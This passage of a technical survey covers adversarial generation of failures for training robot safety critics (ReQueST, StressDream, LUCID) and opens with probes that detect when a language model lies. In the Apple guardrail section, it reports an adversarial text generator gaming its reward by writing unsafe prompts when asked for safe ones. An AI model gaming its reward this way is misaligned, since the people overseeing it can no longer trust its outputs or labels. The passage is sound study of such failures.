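A pair consists of two examples, one safe and one hazardous, that are otherwise as alike as possible. This stops a critic from using shared features to predict the label, but in most pairs the edit changes something else along with the hazard, and the critic can use that instead.

One of the earlier probes was trained on almost 130,000 answers, in pairs that shared a prompt. It scored 0.03 when truth and obedience conflicted, the lowest score of all. In its training data, the true answer always repeated information from the prompt and the false answer contradicted it, so the answers in each pair differed in agreement with the prompt as well as in truth. The code detectors also had a correct original for every inserted bug, but their recall still fell sharply on real bugs.

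Forced-opposite questions worked because they broke the link between truth and obedience. The equivalent for a robot would be to take an edit that causes failures and also apply it where it does no harm. One of Guardian's edits stops the gripper from closing, which ruins an attempt to lift a cup but not an attempt to push a door shut with an open hand. With both cases in training, a critic could no longer identify a failure from the open gripper alone. No study has yet trained a safety critic this way.

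The method requires the designer to guess the shortcut in advance. On another language model, Gemma 4, the probe that relies on the question "Did you lie?" passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly. But it scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role prompt, so it was probably tracking another feature that von Klinski and colleagues had not identified.

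## Keeping generated failures close to real data

A plausibility constraint is a limit or penalty that keeps a generator's output close to what could really happen, usually as judged by a model trained on recorded data. Unlike pairing safe and hazardous examples, it does not require the designer to guess the shortcut in advance, but it is hard to decide how strict to make it. A loose constraint lets through failures that could never occur, while tightening it may exclude real hazards that are rare in the recordings.

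### Usefulness plus likelihood

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, put this choice into a single number. Their algorithm, ReQueST, invents behaviour and asks a user to label it, so that an agent can learn what is dangerous without doing it. ReQueST trains a reward model, which labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe and does not estimate the future. It is therefore closer to a detector than to a safety critic, but its designers had to settle the same question about realism. The algorithm works as follows:

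1. Train a generative model p(τ) on recorded trajectories, where τ is a sequence of states and actions.
2. Search for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ · log p(τ), where J measures how useful a label for it would be.
3. Ask the user to label every transition in that trajectory.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with its predictions.
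5. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned reward model.

Each round runs the search with four versions of J, which favour trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those unlike the ones already labelled. Trajectories with high predicted reward can expose behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good, and those with low predicted reward supply examples of unsafe states.

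The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for an unlikely trajectory. The generative model assigns probabilities to the starting state and to each next state given the action, but not to the actions themselves. A sudden swerve is therefore not penalised, provided that the car then moves as a real car would. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a reward that penalises unlikely disturbances and treats the simulator's response as certain.

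### Three tasks, three best settings

Reddy and colleagues varied λ in three tasks and found a different answer in each.

In the navigation task, a point moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. It starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training, but in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during the test. Each query was a single step from the lower left corner. With λ at zero, that step could end anywhere in the square, including inside the trap. Under strict realism, it could not reach the trap. Reddy and colleagues tried only these two settings and designed the task so that λ at zero should succeed and strict realism should fail, and the results matched. With λ at zero, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real trajectories from the training environment failed 75 percent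 of the time.

A jump across the whole square is impossible, but it did no harm here because the label depended only on where the step ended. It would cause errors in a safety critic, because the recursion would carry the trap's value back to the lower left corner even though no real step leads from that corner to the trap.

In the second task, a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 5 to 9 had to recognise digits from 0 to 4. An intermediate λ worked best. But the generative model had trained on all ten digits, so the likelihood term didn't penalise the ones missing from the classifier's data. The result is weak evidence about hazards that are missing from the generator's data too.

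The strictest setting worked best in the third task, Car Racing, a video game seen from above. Reddy and colleagues write this setting as λ = ∞, but they implement it as a hard constraint in which the search chooses only the actions and the learned dynamics model determines the states that follow. A penalty alone had produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. They also started each query from a real recorded state. The search could still find dangerous driving under these restrictions, and the query with the lowest predicted reward showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. Dropping the search for low-reward trajectories hurt performance in this task more than dropping any other type of search.

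The users in all three tasks were programs that labelled each example from the true answer or a close substitute. Such a program returns a label for any input, whereas a person may have no idea what a garbled image shows, so the experiments probably understate the harm from a low λ. ReQueST's advantage also depended on test conditions that differed from the training conditions. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

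In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty people explored carefully for a total of 160 hours to supply data for the dynamics model. Contractors then rated 700 generated clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. As in Car Racing, the search could change only the actions. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and contractors caused all of them by mistake. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

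This design also makes a frame's source independent of its label, because the network that learned the ratings received only frames predicted by the dynamics model, both in training and when the deployed agent planned its moves. A critic that trains on generated frames but judges camera images lacks this protection.

### Why a floor can succeed where a penalty fails

ReQueST's penalty has a weakness that no choice of λ can repair. Suppose a search can produce three trajectories for a walking robot, each with a severity and a log-likelihood:

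| Trajectory | Severity | Log-likelihood | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.08 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fall | 1 | −20 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Impossible crash | 5 | −60 | **3.8** | **0.2** | −7.0 |
| Slight stumble | 0.4 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | **−0.6** |

The realistic fall doesn't have the highest score at any λ. It beats the impossible crash only if λ is above 0.1 (1 − 20λ > 5 − 60λ), and it beats the stumble only if λ is below 0.04 (1 − 20λ > 0.4 − 5λ). As λ rises, the search switches directly from the impossible crash to the stumble at about 0.084. The fall would need a severity above about 1.65 to score highest for some λ.

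A floor on the log-likelihood solves the problem. With a floor of −30, the search discards the crash and picks the fall, the more severe of the other two. Any floor above −60 and no higher than −20 gives the same result. The designer still has to find that range, which depends on the length of the trajectory because each step adds a term to the log-likelihood.

### Likely is different from typical

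Even a likelihood floor can allow unrealistic output when the generator's input has many dimensions. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers video world models towards failures by adjusting the random noise from which each video starts. In its driving model, this noise consists of about a million numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The likeliest single input is all zeros, but a random draw would never come close to it, because a random vector with a million entries almost always has a length within 3 of 1,000. The all-zero input has a log-density about 500,000 higher than a typical draw, so any floor that accepts ordinary noise also accepts this input, and a penalty for low likelihood pulls the search towards it. The model has never trained on such an input and may turn it into an implausible video.

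StressDream therefore penalises departures from the statistics of ordinary noise. One term keeps the noise vector's length near its usual value. A vector with a single entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere also has the right length, so two more terms penalise correlations between entries and uneven strength across spatial frequencies. For the other half of the objective, a vision-language model scores whether the video shows the event an engineer described, such as coffee beans spilling.

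This search raised the share of high-impact outcomes revealed by the world models from 54 to 94 percent. Using the results to choose safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent. These experiments evaluated and improved policies but did not train a safety critic. Here, "plausible" means that the learned model supports an outcome, whether or not it could happen in the real world.

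### LUCID: two limits on an imagined disturbance

A method that does train a safety critic comes from *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, in which Junwon Seo and Andrea Bajcsy call it LUCID. An adversary inside a latent world model alters the predicted next state to make the robot fail, while a fallback policy tries to prevent the failure. Write f(z, a) for the world model's predicted distribution over next latent states, and f_d(z, a) for the adversary's altered version. The adversary may use any f_d that meets two conditions:

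KL( f_d(z, a) ‖ f(z, a) ) ≤ ε_KL

P( s(z′) > ε_OOD ) ≤ α, where z′ is drawn from f_d(z, a)

The first condition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. If the model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the adversary shifts its centre by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With ε_KL set to 2, the adversary may shift the prediction by up to two standard deviations. This limit is small where the model predicts a narrow range of outcomes and larger where the recordings showed varied outcomes, such as an egg that sometimes slid off a spatula and sometimes flipped.

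The second condition keeps latent states in-distribution by limiting a score s. A separate network assigns this score to each state, and it is low for states that resemble the training data. The KL condition cannot ensure this resemblance, because it measures distance from the world model's own prediction, and a world model sometimes gives high probability to nonsensical states.

To train the adversary, Seo and Bajcsy turn both conditions into penalties. It maximises

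E[ C(z′) − λ₁ · max(0, s(z′) − ε_OOD) ] − λ₂ · max(0, KL − ε_KL)

where C is the danger of the next state, which for a safety filter is the critic's value with the sign reversed. Unlike ReQueST's penalty, these terms are zero as long as the adversary stays within the limits. In the earlier example, a penalty of this form with its threshold at −30 leaves the realistic fall with a score of 1 and gives the impossible crash 5 − 30λ. Every λ above 0.134 selects the fall, so the designer no longer has to hit a narrow range. The limits remain soft, though, and the adversary can still exceed them if the gain in danger is large enough.

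### What happens without each limit

The toy car from the earlier discussion of world models has dynamics simple enough for a grid calculation to find its true unsafe states, so Seo and Bajcsy could measure the critic's own errors. In one test the steering command changed sign at random, and in the other the car drifted by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. False alarms are the share of safe states the critic marked as unsafe, and misses are the share of unsafe states it marked as safe.

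| Version of the filter | False alarms, steering | Misses, steering | False alarms, drift | Misses, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Worst of 10 random predictions | 5.7% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| LUCID without the in-distribution limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| LUCID with half the KL radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
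| LUCID with double the KL radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| LUCID with plain distance instead of KL | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Without the in-distribution limit, the adversary found meaningless latent states that counted as failures, and in the drift test the critic came to treat three quarters of the safe states as unsafe. Halving the KL radius brought back most of the misses that occurred without an adversary. Doubling the radius with the in-distribution limit still in place was nearly as damaging in the drift test as removing the limit. One likely reason is that the limit checks the state but not the step that leads to it, a weakness UNISafe's score was designed to avoid.

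When the critic controlled the car, 3.8 percent of runs failed in the steering test and 2.1 percent in the drift test. With the filter trained without an adversary, 11.4 and 21.8 percent of runs failed. Seo and Bajcsy also reversed the adversary's goal so that it searched for lucky outcomes. Without the in-distribution limit, this adversary generated escapes from positions that had none, and the critic missed 31.8 percent of unsafe states instead of 5.9 percent.

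A harder test used a simulated arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. With one task policy and no filter, the arm succeeded in 44 percent of runs and failed in 54 percent. With LUCID, it succeeded in 73 percent and failed in 19 percent. Without the in-distribution limit, it never succeeded and still failed in 43 percent. A critic that rates nearly everything as dangerous gives its fallback policy little basis for choosing between actions, which may explain why the extra caution didn't prevent these failures.

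LUCID sometimes improved safety with little increase in completed tasks. In another experiment, the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different sets of physical properties. Failures fell from 47 percent without a filter to 11 percent with LUCID, but successes rose only from 33 to 34 percent because most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs.

In a test on real hardware, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. The world model trained on 900 recorded trajectories in which people had marked the failures frame by frame. To vary the friction, the researchers left the spatula bare or covered it with one of two kinds of tape. They replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on all three surfaces, and LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. The ordinary latent filter prevented failures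 only on some of the surfaces. In a separate test with 20 trials per method, a robot policy proposed eight action sequences at a time, and the world model selected the one with the best outcome under the adversary. This raised the success rate from 35 to 70 percent, while selecting by the model's ordinary predictions did not improve it.

### What calibration guarantees

LUCID sets both thresholds by conformal prediction, which UNISafe also uses. For each held-out trajectory, it records the highest divergence between the predicted next state and the one the encoder inferred from the camera. It then sorts these maximums and picks one near the top. The toy car had 1,000 held-out trajectories and a tolerated error rate of 1 percent, so ε_KL was the 991st smallest maximum. The same procedure, applied to the scores s, set the in-distribution threshold.

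If a new trajectory is of the same kind as the held-out ones, there is at least a 99 percent chance that all its real transitions fall within the KL limit, and at least a 99 percent chance that all its states fall within the in-distribution limit. These guarantees are weaker when there are fewer held-out trajectories. The real robot had 50, too few for any threshold of this kind to guarantee an error rate below about 2 percent.

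Like UNISafe's guarantee, these guarantees cover accepting familiar transitions and states, not rejecting impossible ones, as Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge. A network that gave every state the same score would satisfy the in-distribution guarantee, because the threshold would equal that score and the limit would accept everything. Rejecting impossible states depends on how well the scoring network has learned what real states look like. The guarantee also weakens during training, because the adversary steers the imagined trajectories away from the recordings that set the thresholds.

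### A generator that drifted into gibberish

Text generators show what can go wrong when the realism constraint is too weak, and which problems such a constraint doesn't solve. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier trained at Apple to recognise unsafe requests to a chatbot. A larger language model acted as the adversary, writing requests that were meant to be safe or unsafe. It earned more reward the further the classifier's prediction was from the intended label.

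Under loosely constrained reinforcement learning, the generator collapsed quickly. Once it had moved too far from its base model, requests for a safe prompt produced strings of hash signs, the word "and" repeated dozens of times, or a loop of programmers' comments about code that was good enough for now. Ilin and colleagues then trained it with a KL penalty, which kept it close to its version from the previous round. The text stayed readable, but the generator began writing unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and the reverse. This raised its reward because the classifier's loss is highest when the label is wrong. One supposedly safe prompt asked how to manipulate people into believing that something was happening.

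The effect on the classifier appeared in ToxicChat, a test set of real conversations with a chatbot. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) covers all thresholds:

| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets, cleaned | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| With prompts from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With prompts after one round of adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.78 |
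| With prompts after two rounds | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered F1 but raised AUPR, which suggests that the classifier still ranked requests well but needed a different threshold. After two adversarial rounds, both scores were below their starting values. A KL penalty keeps the wording plausible but doesn't ensure that the label is correct, so a generator that writes its own labels needs a separate check on them.

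Filtering the finished examples worked better. Ilin and colleagues converted each synthetic request into a numerical representation of its meaning and kept only those with a similarity of at least 0.60 to real requests. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. The real requests also came from ToxicChat, so the result shows that the filter matched the data to one source, but not that it would help with unfamiliar requests. For rare hazards, it matters whether the filter compares a synthetic request with the average real example or the closest one. Ilin and colleagues describe using the average, but their formula uses the closest. A strange but genuine attack could pass a comparison with the closest example by resembling a single recorded case, but would probably fail a comparison with the average.

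### The hazards that a tight limit excludes

Real catastrophes also differ from ordinary data, so a plausibility constraint that measures distance from recordings of normal operation may reject real disasters as well as impossible ones. Feasibility limits do not solve this problem, because an avoidable accident can still be unlike anything in the recordings.

This can happen with LUCID's two thresholds. Suppose one of the 1,000 held-out trajectories contains a burst tyre, and the world model predicts that trajectory worse than any other. The KL threshold is the 991st smallest of the trajectories' maximum KL values, so the burst-tyre trajectory and eight others exceed it. The adversary may never be able to generate a burst tyre, even though the 99 percent guarantee still holds.

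The KL radius also limits how rare an imagined event can be. If the world model gives an event a probability of p at the next step, making that event certain requires a divergence of log(1/p). That is 3.0 for a probability of 5 percent, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. A radius of 7 would let the adversary make the first two events certain but not the third. If the model gives the event zero probability, no radius is large enough. Seo and Bajcsy accept that their limits are only proxies for plausibility and may exclude critical outcomes. They also accept that no search can recover an outcome the world model has not learned to represent. Seo and colleagues warn that recordings seldom cover every hazard, so a latent safety filter may miss a new one.

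The objection is weaker against constraints on how the world responds than against constraints on how often something happens. In Car Racing, the strict setting required every step to follow the learned dynamics but left the actions free, and the search still found cars speeding off the road. Such a constraint allows unusual sequences of ordinary steps, but it rules out failures that change the dynamics themselves, such as a burst tyre.

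Sometimes a critic can also learn to avoid a hazard that its generator never produces. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with an unsafe state from the dynamics model's training data, generated new clips and collected new ratings. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractors had given low ratings to positions near the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away without any clips of a fall. They point out that this depends on the approach to the danger being visible. It is not visible when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the grip opens. For this case, they suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups, in the hope that it will generalise to porcelain.

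UNISafe also partly addresses this problem by counting high uncertainty as failure, a rule LUCID adopts for the robot's own choices. The rule protects a robot that can stay in familiar situations, but it does not prepare a car for unfamiliar events outside its control, such as a lorry shedding its load just ahead.

A team with even a few recorded failures can measure how much a limit excludes by computing the divergence and in-distribution score for each recording and counting how many fall outside the thresholds. The world model must not have been trained on those recordings, or they will look more familiar than a new hazard would. If the limit excludes many of them, widening it may be a poor remedy, because doubling the KL radius caused many false alarms in the drift test. The team could instead keep the limit on the adversary and add the excluded recordings directly to the critic's training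 data, since real failures don't need a plausibility check.
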